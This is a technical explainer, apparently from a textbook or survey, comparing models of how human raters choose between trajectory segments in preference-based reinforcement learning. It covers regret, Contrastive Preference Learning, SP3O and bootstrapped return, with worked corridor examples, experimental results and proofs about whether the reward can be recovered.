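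### Raters who don't know the best move

Besides the Boltzmann rule, the regret model assumes that raters can tell optimal from suboptimal behaviour, prefer a good decision to a lucky outcome, and know how the environment works. The last assumption is needed because the model computes V* from the real transition probabilities. The bootstrapped-return model does not make this assumption.

Many raters are not experts, and Knox and colleagues accept that their assumption becomes less accurate as expertise falls. They defend it by noting that imitation learning, in which an agent copies human demonstrations, commonly makes a similar assumption, that people can demonstrate behaviour that is optimal, or optimal apart from some noise.

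They also tried to make the delivery task a hard test of the regret model, designing it so that people could easily spot bad behaviour but would struggle to work out the best route from most positions. The regret model still predicted people's choices better than partial return did. This suggests that raters don't have to find the best move, as long as they can see roughly how bad the others are.

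The comparison with imitation learning is fair, but accepting it means giving up the advantage that reward modelling was meant to have over demonstrations. Raters also have to judge whatever strange situations a half-trained agent reaches, whereas demonstrators choose which states they get into.

Raters' random misjudgments tend to average out over many comparisons, but misconceptions they share do not. Suppose a chess program gives up its queen to force checkmate eight moves later, and beginners are shown a clip that ends right after the capture. Most of them mark the sacrifice as a blunder. An algorithm that assumes raters recognise optimal play then has to find a reward function under which the sacrifice was a mistake, perhaps one that rewards keeping the queen for its own sake. More labels from similar raters would only strengthen this inference.

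If the clip ran on to the checkmate, the beginner would see that the sacrifice had worked. When complete runs start from the same position and transitions are deterministic, regret and partial return rank the runs the same way, and a rater only needs to recognise a good result. Raters therefore need the most expertise for short clips that stop before the consequences appear, and researchers prefer these clips because people can judge them in a few seconds.

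## Learning a policy directly from regret-based preferences

The regret model needs so much computation because the algorithm must recompute V* for every candidate reward. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), developed by Hejna and colleagues, avoids computing V*. It fits a policy directly to people's choices, without estimating a reward function or running reinforcement learning.

### From advantages to action probabilities

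CPL relies on maximum entropy reinforcement learning, a variant in which the agent also earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. Each action adds −α log π(a|s) to the reward, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and α is a positive temperature. An action the agent was certain to take earns no bonus, while an action with probability 0.5 earns 0.69α. The best policy therefore no longer takes the best action every time. It follows the same softmax rule that utility models use for people's choices, with Q-values as the scores:

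π*(a|s) = e^(Q*(s,a)/α) / Σ_b e^(Q*(s,b)/α)

The sum runs over all actions b. V* now includes the expected bonuses, and it equals α times the logarithm of that sum, so the denominator is e^(V*(s)/α). Therefore

π*(a|s) = e^((Q*(s,a) − V*(s))/α) = e^(A*(s,a)/α)

A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s)

In this setting, an action's optimal advantage is the temperature α times the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy takes it. If stepping right is worth 2 more than stepping left and α is 1, the optimal policy steps right 88% of the time and left 12%. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.13 and −2.13, which differ by 2, as do the ordinary advantages of 0 and −2.

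A learner could try to fit the advantages themselves. But a function is only a valid advantage function if e^(A/α) adds up to 1 over the actions in every state, and this is hard to enforce when actions are continuous, like the torques of a robot's joints. A policy's probabilities add up to 1 by construction, so Hejna and colleagues put the policy into the regret model in place of the advantages:

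score of a segment = α Σ log π(a|s), summed over its steps

loss = −log logistic(score of preferred segment − score of rejected segment)

The formula allows for a discount on later steps, but they used none in their experiments with CPL.

With α = 1 and a policy that starts out stepping left or right with equal probability, segments L and R from the corridor each score 2 × log 0.5 = −1.39. The predicted probability that a person prefers R is therefore 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If the person picks R, gradient descent makes right steps more likely. Once the policy steps right 88% of the time in every cell, R scores 2 × −0.13 ≈ −0.25 and L scores 2 × −2.13 ≈ −4.25. The difference of 4 gives a predicted probability of 0.98 for R and a loss of 0.02. We got the same prediction from the regret model using V*, but this calculation didn't use the rewards or the location of the goal.

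Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited choices from people who follow the regret model, CPL finds the optimal policy. The choice probabilities determine the scores up to a constant, and the requirement that action probabilities add up to 1 determines that constant. They also prove that with any amount of data, CPL learns the optimal policy for some reward function. This second guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the proof uses the learned policy's own log-probabilities as the reward, which would work for a bad policy too.

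The change of setting also slightly changes the assumption about people. If two actions are equally good and all others are much worse, the best policy takes each half the time, so each has an advantage of −0.69α. A perfect segment through open ground, where many routes are equally good, would therefore score lower than a perfect segment through a narrow passage. Under ordinary regret, both would score zero. It's hard to see why people would make this distinction, although the difference in scores shrinks as α gets smaller.

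### Actions that nobody has judged

With limited data, many different policies can fit people's choices equally well. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, in which people compare only the first two and prefer each equally often. The loss is lowest whenever those two actions have equal probabilities. Policies with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) therefore fit equally well, although the second usually takes the action that nobody compared. On a robot, such an action could easily lead to states that are not in the data.

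To fix this, they multiply the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. With α = 1, both policies in the example had a loss of 0.69 per comparison. Setting λ = 0.5 raises the first policy's loss to 0.88 and the second's to 1.43, so training now favours the first, which keeps to the actions in the data. However, the loss no longer matches the regret model exactly, and the proof about unlimited data covers only the version without λ.

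### Robot arms and a simulated expert

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm such as opening a drawer or picking an object out of a bin. They trained policies until they succeeded roughly half the time, recorded their behaviour, and cut the recordings into segments of 64 steps. The dense datasets contained comparisons between every pair of 2,500 segments, and the sparse ones contained 10,000 comparisons from 20,000 segments.

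A program generated the labels. The researchers trained an expert policy to a 100% success rate and used its value estimates to calculate each segment's regret. Several ways of calculating regret are equivalent in theory but gave different results in practice, so the researchers chose the one whose results usually matched the others best. That method computes the change in expected return, which equals negated regret here because transitions are deterministic.

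The main baseline, P-IQL, first fits a reward function by assuming that preferences follow partial return, then trains a policy on that reward. With numerical descriptions of the scene as input, CPL did better than the earlier methods on five of the six tasks with sparse comparisons, and better still with dense ones. With camera images and dense comparisons, it beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on another. With images and sparse comparisons, the two performed about equally on most tasks. Training on images took 10.2 hours for CPL and 16.5 for P-IQL, and CPL used 2.1 million parameters compared with P-IQL's 9.6 million.

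CPL also outperformed the behaviour it learned from, by margins that varied widely between tasks. On the drawer task, 60% of the recorded runs succeeded, and CPL reached 84% with dense comparisons. On a button-pressing task, the success rate rose from 16% in the recorded runs to 25% with CPL. The CPL figures are the peaks of averaged learning curves, so a user would need to know when to stop training to match them.

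Since the labels followed regret, the experiment tests how well CPL learns when its assumption is true. P-IQL's assumption was false, but this may not have reduced its performance much, because the reward it learns from such labels approximates the optimal advantage. Hejna and colleagues prove that using the exact optimal advantage as the reward would give the same optimal policy.

### The policy behind the segment

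Taehyun Cho and colleagues object in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that CPL ignores which policy produced a segment. A* assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the current action, even if the segment came from an agent that rarely does. Their definition of regret keeps V* but replaces Q* with Q^π, the Q-value under the policy π that produced the segment:

regret of a step = V*(s) − Q^π(s, a)

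Suppose an agent in cell 3 of the corridor steps right, but its policy then wastes four moves on average before reaching the goal. V*(3) is −2 and Q^π is −6, so the step has a regret of 4. Knox and colleagues would give it a regret of 0, because stepping right was the best move.

Cho and colleagues argue that leaving out the policy leads to what they call likelihood mismatch. In their example, a good policy does best by going through one state, where it earns 20, while a poor policy does better through another, where it earns 10. The labels then favour the first state in some comparisons and the second in others. A learner that assumes all the segments came from the optimal policy has to attribute the contradiction to randomness in the environment, and it ranks the two states wrongly.

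This objection applies only if people count an agent's expected later mistakes against its current action. If they judge each action by A*, the policy that generated a segment has no effect on their choices, and there is no mismatch to correct. But people may well count later mistakes, since the dog trainers in the previous section judged the same step differently depending on the dog's record.

To correct the mismatch, Cho and colleagues split the regret of a step into two parts:

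V* − Q^π = (V* − Q*) + (Q* − Q^π)

The first part comes from the action itself and equals −α log π*(a|s), as in CPL. The second comes from what the agent does afterwards and provably equals α times the expected, discounted sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between π and π* in the states the agent then visits. This divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Training therefore moves the learned policy towards the policies that generated preferred segments and away from those that generated rejected ones.

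Calculating the second part exactly would require running the old policy forward from every step. Cho and colleagues instead use the next few steps of the recorded segment as a single sample. If the dataset doesn't say which policy produced a segment, they assume it was one that takes the recorded actions with probability 1.

These shortcuts bring the method close to CPL. The score is again made of the learned policy's log-probabilities, but most actions count about twice, once for themselves and once as part of the future of earlier steps. Knowing the old policies adds only a fixed offset for each pair, which depends on how likely those policies were to take the recorded actions, and using the assumed policies removes this offset.

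The researchers ran the same six MetaWorld tasks on new data. Some datasets came from policies with a success rate of about 50%, and others mixed in policies with a success rate of about 20%. Averaged over the tasks, the success rates in percent were as follows:

| Dataset | Imitating preferred segments | CPL | P-IQL | Policy-labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% policies, dense | 58 | 51 | 63 | 68 |
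| 50% policies, sparse | 55 | 51 | 69 | 72 |
| Mixed policies, dense | 43 | 34 | 52 | 57 |
| Mixed policies, sparse | 44 | 40 | 58 | 66 |

The policy-labeled method has the highest average on every dataset, although P-IQL beats it on some individual tasks. Its lead over CPL is large, but likelihood mismatch probably doesn't explain all of it, because CPL also did worse than imitating the preferred segments, which also ignores the old policies. Cho and colleagues say their labels may be noisier than those of Hejna and colleagues because they did not retrain the expert's value estimates on the recorded behaviour. They also kept the parts of each recording that followed a success, which Hejna and colleagues had cut. On the original CPL data, the policy-labeled method and CPL performed about equally well.

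The labels again came from a trained expert's value estimates, apparently by much the same procedure as before, which doesn't depend on the policy that produced a segment. If so, the simulated raters judged as CPL assumes, and the experiment can't show whether real raters take the agent's policy into account.

A more direct test of the correction compares known policies with assumed ones. Assuming the policies reduced performance only slightly when the data came from policies of similar skill, but substantially when the data was mixed. This fits the argument that knowing a segment's source matters more when the sources differ.

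### Expecting the agent to carry on as before

Assmus and colleagues also train a policy without a reward function, but they don't expect raters to know what optimal behaviour looks like. Their method, Segment Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization (SP3O), assumes that people add the rewards in a segment to an estimate of what the agent will earn if it keeps following its current policy. For a segment of k actions, the score is

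r_1 + γ r_2 + … + γ^(k−2) r_(k−1) + γ^(k−1) Q̂(s_k, a_k)

where Q̂ is the Q-value of the last action under the policy being watched, plus an error of at most ν in either direction. Raters still have to understand how the environment responds to this one policy, and they may be able to learn that from watching it. The regret model asks more of them, since they have to know what the best policy would achieve.

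The score lies between partial return and regret, as the corridor example shows. Suppose raters expect the agent to walk straight to the goal from wherever a segment ends. Without discounting, L then scores −2 − 4 = −6 and R scores −2 − 2 = −4, so the model predicts that 88% of choices will favour R. Partial return predicts 50% and regret 98%. Regret favours R more strongly because it also accounts for R starting further from the goal. SP3O's score ignores the starting state, so a segment can be favoured just because it started in a good place. Over many comparisons, this adds noise but not bias to the training, because the policy update takes the starting state as given.

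SP3O works in rounds:

1. Run the current policy, cut its trajectories into segments, and pair them at random.
2. Ask several raters about each pair, and convert the share who chose the first segment into a score difference. If 73% chose it, the difference is 1.
3. Make the actions in the better segments more likely, in proportion to the difference, while limiting how far the policy can move before the next round.

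Assmus and colleagues prove that, when the segments come from the current policy, the direction of improvement that they give is the same as the one complete trajectories would give. They also derive a limit on the error in estimating how good a policy is. If raters watch N steps in total, then with probability 1 − δ the error is at most

(1/(1 − γ)) × √(k log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(k−1) ν

The first term grows with segment length because raters have fewer segments to compare when each one is longer. The second shrinks, though slowly, because the rater's guess about the future is discounted more. With γ = 0.99, 96% of the error in the guess remains for segments of 5 steps and 61% for segments of 50. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best segment length increased with the number of steps that raters could watch, consistent with the formula.

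Experiments on three simulated robots compared SP3O with three other methods that don't use a reward model. With the longest runs, SP3O beat all three methods on every robot for at least one of the segment lengths tested. When used to make a language model's output less toxic, SP3O beat an online version of Direct Preference Optimization and roughly matched P3O, the method it generalises. The experiments didn't include CPL or the policy-labeled method, so it isn't clear which regret-like score works best.

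In the robot tests, the simulated raters had an advantage that people lack, because the program set Q̂ to the reward the agent actually earned in the rest of the run. In the language test, a toxicity classifier scored each sentence by itself, without estimating what would follow. Neither experiment shows whether people can predict how an agent will continue, an ability the model depends on.

### The few tests with human labels

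Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on human choices, using existing labels for two simulated walking robots. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 comparisons, so they first trained a model to predict which of two whole segments the person would prefer, and used its predictions as additional labels. The table gives the scores, where higher is better. Preference Transformer, like P-IQL, learns a reward model first.

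| Robot and data | CPL | P-IQL | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 100 labels | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
| Walker, 500 labels | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| Hopper, 100 labels | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| Hopper, 500 labels | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |

CPL clearly won one of the four comparisons and clearly lost another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that it lost because one person labeled that dataset by following rules planned in advance, which may not have resembled regret. This explanation is plausible, but labels made this way are also poor evidence of how people choose spontaneously.

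Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, used human labels from two simulated driving tasks to compare CPL with a method that learns separate models of reward and safety, and with their own method, which adds safety labels to a version of CPL. People then judged the resulting drives without knowing which method had produced them. On average, 77% of CPL's drives were safe, compared with 63% for the method with learned models and 85% for the paper's method. CPL also did slightly better than the method with learned models at completing the task. The comparison used only ten drives per method in each of three training runs. CPL also received a single overall preference for each pair, while the other methods received separate judgments of safety and task completion, so the result is weak evidence about regret in particular.

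*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) replaces the human rater with a vision-language model, an AI system that processes both images and text. It trains a policy on the model's labels using a contrastive method similar to CPL.

### What is lost without a reward function

A policy specifies how to act in the environment where it was learned, but usually not why. If someone opened the passage from cell 1 of the corridor to the goal, a learned reward would still be valid, but a CPL policy would keep moving right from cell 2 until it was retrained on new comparisons.

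It is possible to work backwards from the policy to a reward, but only partly. Cho and colleagues show that in the maximum entropy setting a policy is optimal for every reward function of the form

r(s, a) = α log π*(a|s) + β(s) − γ E[β(s′)]

where E stands for the average over possible next states and β can be any function of the state. The terms with β are a case of potential shaping, which changes rewards without changing the optimal policy. All these reward functions recommend the same behaviour in the original corridor, but they can disagree once the passage opens. The policy alone doesn't reveal which β is right.

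A reward model also lets an agent practise without further help from people, because it can score behaviour that nobody has watched. In tests by Hejna and colleagues, CPL learned only from a fixed set of recordings. Cho and colleagues note that going much beyond such a set requires new behaviour and new labels. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O needs comparisons throughout training. With runs of 1,000 steps and segments of 20, their robot experiments would have used about 11 million simulated answers, since each pair received 50 and training lasted 100 rounds. Christiano and colleagues had trained simulated robots with 700 labels.

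Learning a policy without a reward model doesn't always take so many labels. Cho and colleagues ran their method with new data collected throughout training. On five MetaWorld tasks, it performed about as well as PEBBLE, which learns a reward model, and it used the same number of comparisons and 8.8% as many parameters. The labels were again simulated.

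## The bootstrapped-return model, in which people add what they expect to follow

The regret model assumes that raters know what the best policy would achieve, and SP3O assumes that they can roughly predict what the current policy will earn. Marklund and Van Roy assume neither. In their model, people add up the reward in a segment and then add the reward they expect to follow, even if that expectation is badly wrong. For a segment with T actions, the score is

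bootstrapped return = r(s_0, a_0) + … + r(s_(T−1), a_(T−1)) + V(s_T)

V has no asterisk because it is the person's own estimate of the return after the last state, which need not be the optimal value. In reinforcement learning, bootstrapping means using an estimate in place of rewards not yet received, and the same sum is often called the N-step return. Knox and colleagues had already tried a version with V*, because they found it plausible that raters would ignore the value of a segment's starting state. Marklund and Van Roy let V be any function of the state.

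If a viewer of the corridor has correct expectations, her V equals V*. Segments L and R then score −6 and −4, as they did under SP3O, and she picks R with probability logistic(2), about 0.88.

Now suppose she wrongly believes in the hidden passage from cell 1 to the goal. She expects to need only one more move from cell 1, so V(1) is −1 and L scores −3. R still scores −4, and she picks L 73% of the time. Her reward function is the same in both cases, but her false belief reverses which option she usually picks.

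### A treasure and a wall

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate their objections to both rival scores with a robot in a grid. The rater wants the robot to reach a treasure quickly, so reaching the treasure gives a large reward and each step on the way gives a reward of −1. Segment A is a single step to the left edge of the grid, and segment B is two steps towards the treasure.

Partial return predicts a 73% to 27% preference for A only because A is shorter, whatever the rater believes. She might think the left edge is a dead end, in which case B is clearly better. Or she might think the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure, in which case A is better.

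The regret model accounts for the future, but the algorithm calculates that future from the true transition probabilities. Suppose the rater picks A because she wrongly believes the grid wraps around. The algorithm assumes she knows the left edge is a dead end, so it can explain her choice only by inferring a large reward on the left. A robot trained on that reward will keep trying to walk through the wall.

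A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can also explain the rater's preference by supposing that the rater expects a lot of reward to follow from the left edge. It can assign a high V to that edge and leave the reward at the treasure.

In principle, the regret model could be fixed by calculating advantages from the rater's own beliefs about the grid, but the algorithm would then need detailed information about those beliefs. In the bootstrapped-return model, V combines all her expectations, including how the environment works and how well the robot will act, into one number per state, so the learner doesn't need to identify which of her beliefs is wrong.

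### The Alignment Theorem

People can only compare short segments, but a designer wants to know how they would rank whole futures. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the first ranking determines the second, provided that two axioms hold. They write ⪰_∂ for the person's ranking of segments and ⪰ for the person's ranking of lotteries, where a lottery is a probability distribution over infinite runs. The axioms are as follows:

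1. Reward representation. There is a reward function r that expresses ⪰. This means that ℓ ⪰ ℓ′ exactly when v(ℓ) − v(ℓ′) has a limit of at least 0 as the discount factor γ approaches 1, where v is a lottery's expected discounted return under r.
2. Alignment. There are a policy π and transition probabilities P such that, for all segments h and h′, h ⪰_∂ h′ exactly when F(h) ⪰ F(h′). F(h) is the lottery over runs that begin with h and continue according to π and P.

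Under the first axiom, the person prefers the lottery with the higher average reward per step. If the averages are equal, she prefers the one that gains more in total along the way.

Under the second axiom, a person compares two segments by imagining how each would continue. Their beliefs about the policy π and the transition probabilities P can be wrong, but must be the same for every segment. The axiom also requires that the long-run share of time the imagined continuation spends in each state does not depend on where it starts.

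The theorem has two parts:

1. There is a pair (r, V) that expresses ⪰_∂. That is, h ⪰_∂ h′ exactly when the bootstrapped return of h is at least as high as that of h′.
2. If a pair (r, V) expresses ⪰_∂, then r expresses ⪰.

The second part matters most in practice. If an algorithm finds any r and V that together match all of the person's choices between segments, then r captures her long-run goals and the algorithm can discard V.

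In the proof of the first part, the runs she imagines may have infinite total reward, so Marklund and Van Roy subtract the long-run average reward from every step. This average is the same for every segment because she imagines that the starting point makes no difference in the long run. The adjusted rewards after the segment then add up to a finite number that depends only on the segment's last state, and this number serves as V. Comparing two imagined futures is therefore equivalent to comparing two bootstrapped returns, where r is the true reward minus a constant.

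The second part has to show that no essentially different reward function fits the same choices. It uses segments that end in the same state, so that V cancels and only the rewards count. Suppose two reward functions both fit, but still disagree about some step after each is rescaled so that its worst step is worth 0 and its best step 1. The disputed step is worth 0.7 under the first function and 0.5 under the second. One segment of 1,000 steps repeats the disputed step throughout, and another of the same length mixes the best step with the worst in a ratio of 60 to 40. The first function scores these segments 700 and 600, while the second scores them 500 and 600. The functions predict opposite choices, so they cannot both fit.

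Two reward functions that fit the person's preferences can therefore differ only in scale and by a constant. Neither difference affects how the person ranks infinite runs, because the constant adds the same amount to every step and every run lasts forever. Economists usually measure how much more someone wants one thing than another by offering gambles. This proof instead uses long segments that mix good and bad steps.

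These long segments are also the least realistic part of the argument. Marklund and Van Roy define a segment as any finite sequence of states and actions, whether or not the environment could produce it. To repeat "step right from cell 3" a thousand times, the agent would have to reappear in cell 3 after every step. That can't happen in the environment, so the theorem doesn't establish whether comparisons of real recordings are enough.

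### Who falls outside the axioms

The first axiom rules out anyone whose goals are not a sum of rewards for individual steps. The partial return and regret models share this limitation, since both also assume a reward function of this form.

The second rules out people who think that events in a segment can have permanent effects. Someone might believe that a rover that tips over will stay down forever, while an upright one will collect samples forever. The long-run average reward then depends on what happened in the segment. A lasting difference in the average outweighs any finite amount of reward, so no finite V could represent this person's preferences. This assumption still allows people to believe that every run eventually reaches the same final state, such as the corridor's goal.

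The second axiom also rules out some people who judge by partial return, for whom V is zero everywhere. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with a single action and two states, a good one worth 1 per step and a bad one worth −1. Compare a segment that moves from the good state to the bad one with an empty segment in the good state. Their bootstrapped returns are 1 and 0, so the person prefers the first. But both segments start in the good state, and the first then makes the worst possible transition, so the second should look at least as good whatever future the person imagines.

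They fix this by adding a fictitious state worth 0 and a fictitious action that leads to it. The person can then imagine that everything stops when the segment ends, which satisfies the axiom. A corollary shows that the theorem still holds when restricted to the original states and actions. Partial return is therefore the special case of their model in which people expect nothing to follow.

### Fitting two functions at once

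The learner adjusts r and V together to reduce the usual cross-entropy loss. The functions can be the outputs of a neural network. In a small environment, they can instead be tables with one entry per state-action pair for r and one per state for V. The corridor has six cells with two actions in each, so it would need 12 entries for r and 6 for V.

Fitting this model takes far less computation than fitting a reward under the regret model. V is a free function fitted to the labels, so the learner doesn't have to solve the task again whenever r changes, and it doesn't need the transition probabilities.

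The labels can separate the two functions even though every choice depends on their sum. The mistaken viewer of the corridor shows how. When she compares one-move segments from cell 2, moving left scores −1 + V(1) = −2 and moving right scores −1 + V(3) = −3, so she picks the left move 73% of the time. From this alone, nobody could tell whether she thinks arriving in cell 1 is worth a point more than arriving in cell 3 or expects a point more to follow.

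Now suppose both segments return to cell 2, one through cell 1 and the other through cell 3. Both score −2 + V(2), and she picks each half the time. If she valued being in cell 1 for its own sake, she would prefer the first segment, so the extra point must belong to V. Without V in the formula, the learner would have to put at least some of that point into the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* examines the consequences of this error.

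The method relies on people seeing what happens as well as what the agent does. Inverse reinforcement learning uses only people's own actions as evidence. Someone who walks towards a wall could want to be at the wall or expect to pass through it, and her actions alone may not reveal which. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that learning from choices between recordings may require weaker assumptions than inverse reinforcement learning, because a rater can see to some extent whether her goals are being met.

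Unlike Assmus and colleagues, Marklund and Van Roy set no limit on how wrong people's expectations can be, because their learner estimates the expectations along with the reward.

### Two raters who disagree about walls

Marklund and Van Roy tested the fitting procedure in a five-by-five grid. They simulated two raters who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. That cell had a reward of 1 and every other cell had 0. Both raters believed that at each step the robot had a 90% chance of getting closer to the goal and would otherwise stay put. The first rater knew that walls were solid. The second thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so she considered every corner close to the goal and gave it a high value.

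The researchers generated segments of length 3 from random starting cells and random moves. Each simulated rater scored the segments by bootstrapped return, using her own V, and chose according to the logistic rule. The learner then fitted tables for r and V. To measure the error, the researchers rescaled the learned reward to run from 0 to 1 and took the root mean squared difference from the true reward across the grid.

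Removing pairs that ended in the same cell made the problem harder. The learner still recovered the same reward function from both raters, and needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1.

That is a lot of comparisons for 25 cells. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues reported, they would take a person between 12 and 21 hours. The number of comparisons may not carry over to a larger task, because a table learns about each cell separately, while a neural network can apply what it learns about one state to similar ones. An agent may also behave well with a less accurate reward function. Marklund and Van Roy measured only the error in the reward, so the experiment doesn't show how soon a robot trained on it would head for the right corner.

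Learning slowed significantly when the first rater's values were multiplied by 2, 4 or 8, probably because large values make differences in reward harder to detect from choices. If two segments end in states of equal value, a difference of 1 in reward moves the probability of a choice from 50% to 73%. If one segment leads by 8 because of where it ends, the same difference in its favor moves the probability from 99.97% to 99.99%, a change that would take a very large number of labels to detect.

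Learning sped up when every segment ended in the same cell, especially when the values were large. The two segments' end values then cancel, so each label depends only on reward. This is easy to arrange in a small grid but would be much harder with a walking robot, where two recordings almost never end with every joint in exactly the same position.

The experiment shows that the learner can separate goals from beliefs when raters follow the model, but it involved no human raters. If people actually judged by V*, learning V from labels would also be unnecessary, because V* can be computed from the reward and the transition probabilities. The model treats V as a second unknown function to allow for raters' mistakes.

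The model also treats the rater's beliefs as fixed. A rater who thinks the grid wraps around may change her mind after watching the robot bump into the left wall, and V would then change partway through the labelling. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling the rater as uncertain about the environment and updating her beliefs after each recording.

Van Roy (2025) adds in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* that the person may keep track of different things from the learner, a difficulty that affects r as well as V. Someone watching a delivery robot might remember that it dropped a parcel ten seconds ago, while the learner's state records only where the robot is now. The learner then has to infer which features of the past matter to the viewer before it can infer what she wants.

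### The value of the starting state

Even with perfectly informed raters, bootstrapped return favours R less strongly than regret does because, like SP3O's score, it ignores the starting state.

The two models can predict opposite preferences. Suppose one segment starts in cell 4, next to the goal, and steps left and then back again. The other starts in cell 0 and takes two steps right. The bootstrapped returns are −2 − 1 = −3 and −2 − 3 = −5, so that model predicts that people will choose the first segment 88% of the time. The first segment has a regret of 2 and the second a regret of 0, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the second 88% of the time. The predictions differ because only the bootstrapped-return model gives an agent credit for starting in a good place.

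Change in expected return subtracts V* of the first state, so it matches regret when transitions are deterministic, but like bootstrapped return, it counts luck when they are random. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that this score, unlike bootstrapped return, assumes that raters know how the environment works and use the values of an optimal policy. Marklund and Van Roy note that they could extend their model with another learned quantity for the starting state. The model would then also cover the deterministic form of regret, but the learner would have to estimate a third function.

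The four scores often give the same choice probabilities because a term that is the same for both segments cancels. The table shows which scores agree for a given pair if people expect nothing to follow a terminal state.

| Pair of segments | Random transitions | Deterministic transitions |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | None | Change in expected return and regret |
| Same first state | Bootstrapped return with V = V* and change in expected return | Bootstrapped return with V = V*, change in expected return and regret |
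| Same last state, or both end in terminal states | Partial return and bootstrapped return | Partial return and bootstrapped return; separately, change in expected return and regret |
| Same first state, and either the same last state or both end in terminal states | Partial return, bootstrapped return and change in expected return | All four |

Short clips cut from the middle of different runs usually belong in the top row, where the choice of score matters most. Complete runs from a fixed starting point belong in the bottom row.

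Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, chose complete runs for this reason. They needed simulated raters for tasks such as controlling traffic and giving insulin, and thought that regret would imitate people better than partial return. But calculating regret in these tasks would have taken an extremely large amount of computation, so they had the raters compare whole runs by total reward. They reasoned that these runs begin and end in the same state, so total reward ranks them the same way as change in expected return. This meant the learner had to infer which steps made one run better than another, in runs of up to 5,760 steps.

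## Whether the reward can be recovered from the preferences

Even if people judged exactly as a utility model assumes and answered every possible comparison as often as the learner wanted, their answers might fit several reward functions. An agent trained on the wrong one could behave badly. Whether this can happen under a given model is a mathematical question, separate from whether real people choose as the model assumes.

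### A test that a model can fail

Knox and colleagues call a model identifiable if it passes the following test:

1. Pick an environment, a true reward function, a discount factor and a segment length.
2. Use the model to generate labels for every pair of segments of that length, with each pair appearing infinitely often.
3. Find every combination of reward function and discount factor that minimises the cross-entropy loss on those labels, using the same model to calculate the probabilities.
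4. Check that each combination has exactly the same optimal policies as the true one.

A model has to pass for every possible choice in step 1, so one counterexample fails it. But the learned reward only has to work in the environment where people made the comparisons, and it doesn't have to equal the true reward or rank mediocre policies correctly.

### Why the regret model passes

Under any reward function, optimal segments have a regret of 0 and all other segments have a higher regret. Partial return has no such reference point, since a partial return of −2 could be the best available or the worst.

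The proof by Knox and colleagues relies on the fact that regret cannot fall below zero. With unlimited labels, a reward function that minimises the loss must reproduce the true preference probability for every pair of segments, so it ranks all segments in the same order as the true reward does. The top-ranked segments are those with zero regret. They contain only optimal actions, and every optimal action appears in at least one of them, because an agent can take that action and then continue optimally. These segments therefore identify all the optimal actions in each state. The optimal policies are those that use only these actions, so the learned reward and the true reward have the same optimal policies.

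In the corridor, the top segments are those in which the agent never steps left. Any reward function that gives zero regret to exactly these segments makes walking right the best policy, even if it assigns very different numbers to individual moves.

The proof's only assumptions about choice are that people pick the segment with less regret more than half the time and split evenly when the regrets are equal, so it covers both the noiseless rule and the Boltzmann rule. When two routes are equally good, the even split also lets the learner find out that both are optimal. A demonstration of one route leaves open whether the other is just as good, which Knox and colleagues mention as a source of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning.

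The theorem assumes that the learner calculates regret exactly. In their experiments, Knox and colleagues used a set of policies to approximate regret, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to their method.

### Where partial return fails

Knox and colleagues show that preferences based on partial return aren't always enough to recover the reward. They start with people who never make mistakes. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with even odds of winning some amount or losing 10, and either choice ends the run. If a win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If a win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so the agent should choose the safe option. In both cases, people who judge by partial return prefer the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss. Their labels are therefore identical and can't determine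 the best action.

Regret-based labels do differ. If a win pays 11, the safe option has a regret of 0.5, and the gamble has a regret of 0 whether it wins or loses. The gamble's two outcomes therefore tie, and both beat the safe option. If a win pays 9, the safe option beats both.

Knox and colleagues relate this difference to the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Ranking outcomes reveals only their order. Ranking gambles also reveals how far apart the outcomes are, which matters for decisions under risk. A person who judges by regret is in effect ranking gambles, but one who judges by the change in expected return is ranking outcomes, so that model fails here as well.

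Partial return can also fail when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can leave a room directly, with a reward of −10, or by a detour of two steps with a reward of −4 each. The detour is better because its total reward is −8. If each of its steps had a reward of −6, the total would be −12 and the direct exit would be better. In both cases, the direct exit loses to either detour step in noiseless comparisons between single steps, and the two detour steps tie, so these preferences can't show which route is better. Longer clips would solve this problem, but Knox and colleagues can construct a similar task for any fixed clip length by making the detour one step longer than the clip.

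Another weakness of partial return is that adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy without changing preferences between segments of equal length. This can happen in variable-horizon tasks, where runs from the same state can last different numbers of steps. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c × k to the score of a segment with k steps. Two segments of equal length therefore gain the same amount, and every choice probability stays the same, with or without noise. In the corridor, adding 2 changes the reward for each move from −1 to +1. Segments L and R still tie, at +2 each instead of −2, but the best policy is now to avoid the goal and earn +1 per move forever.

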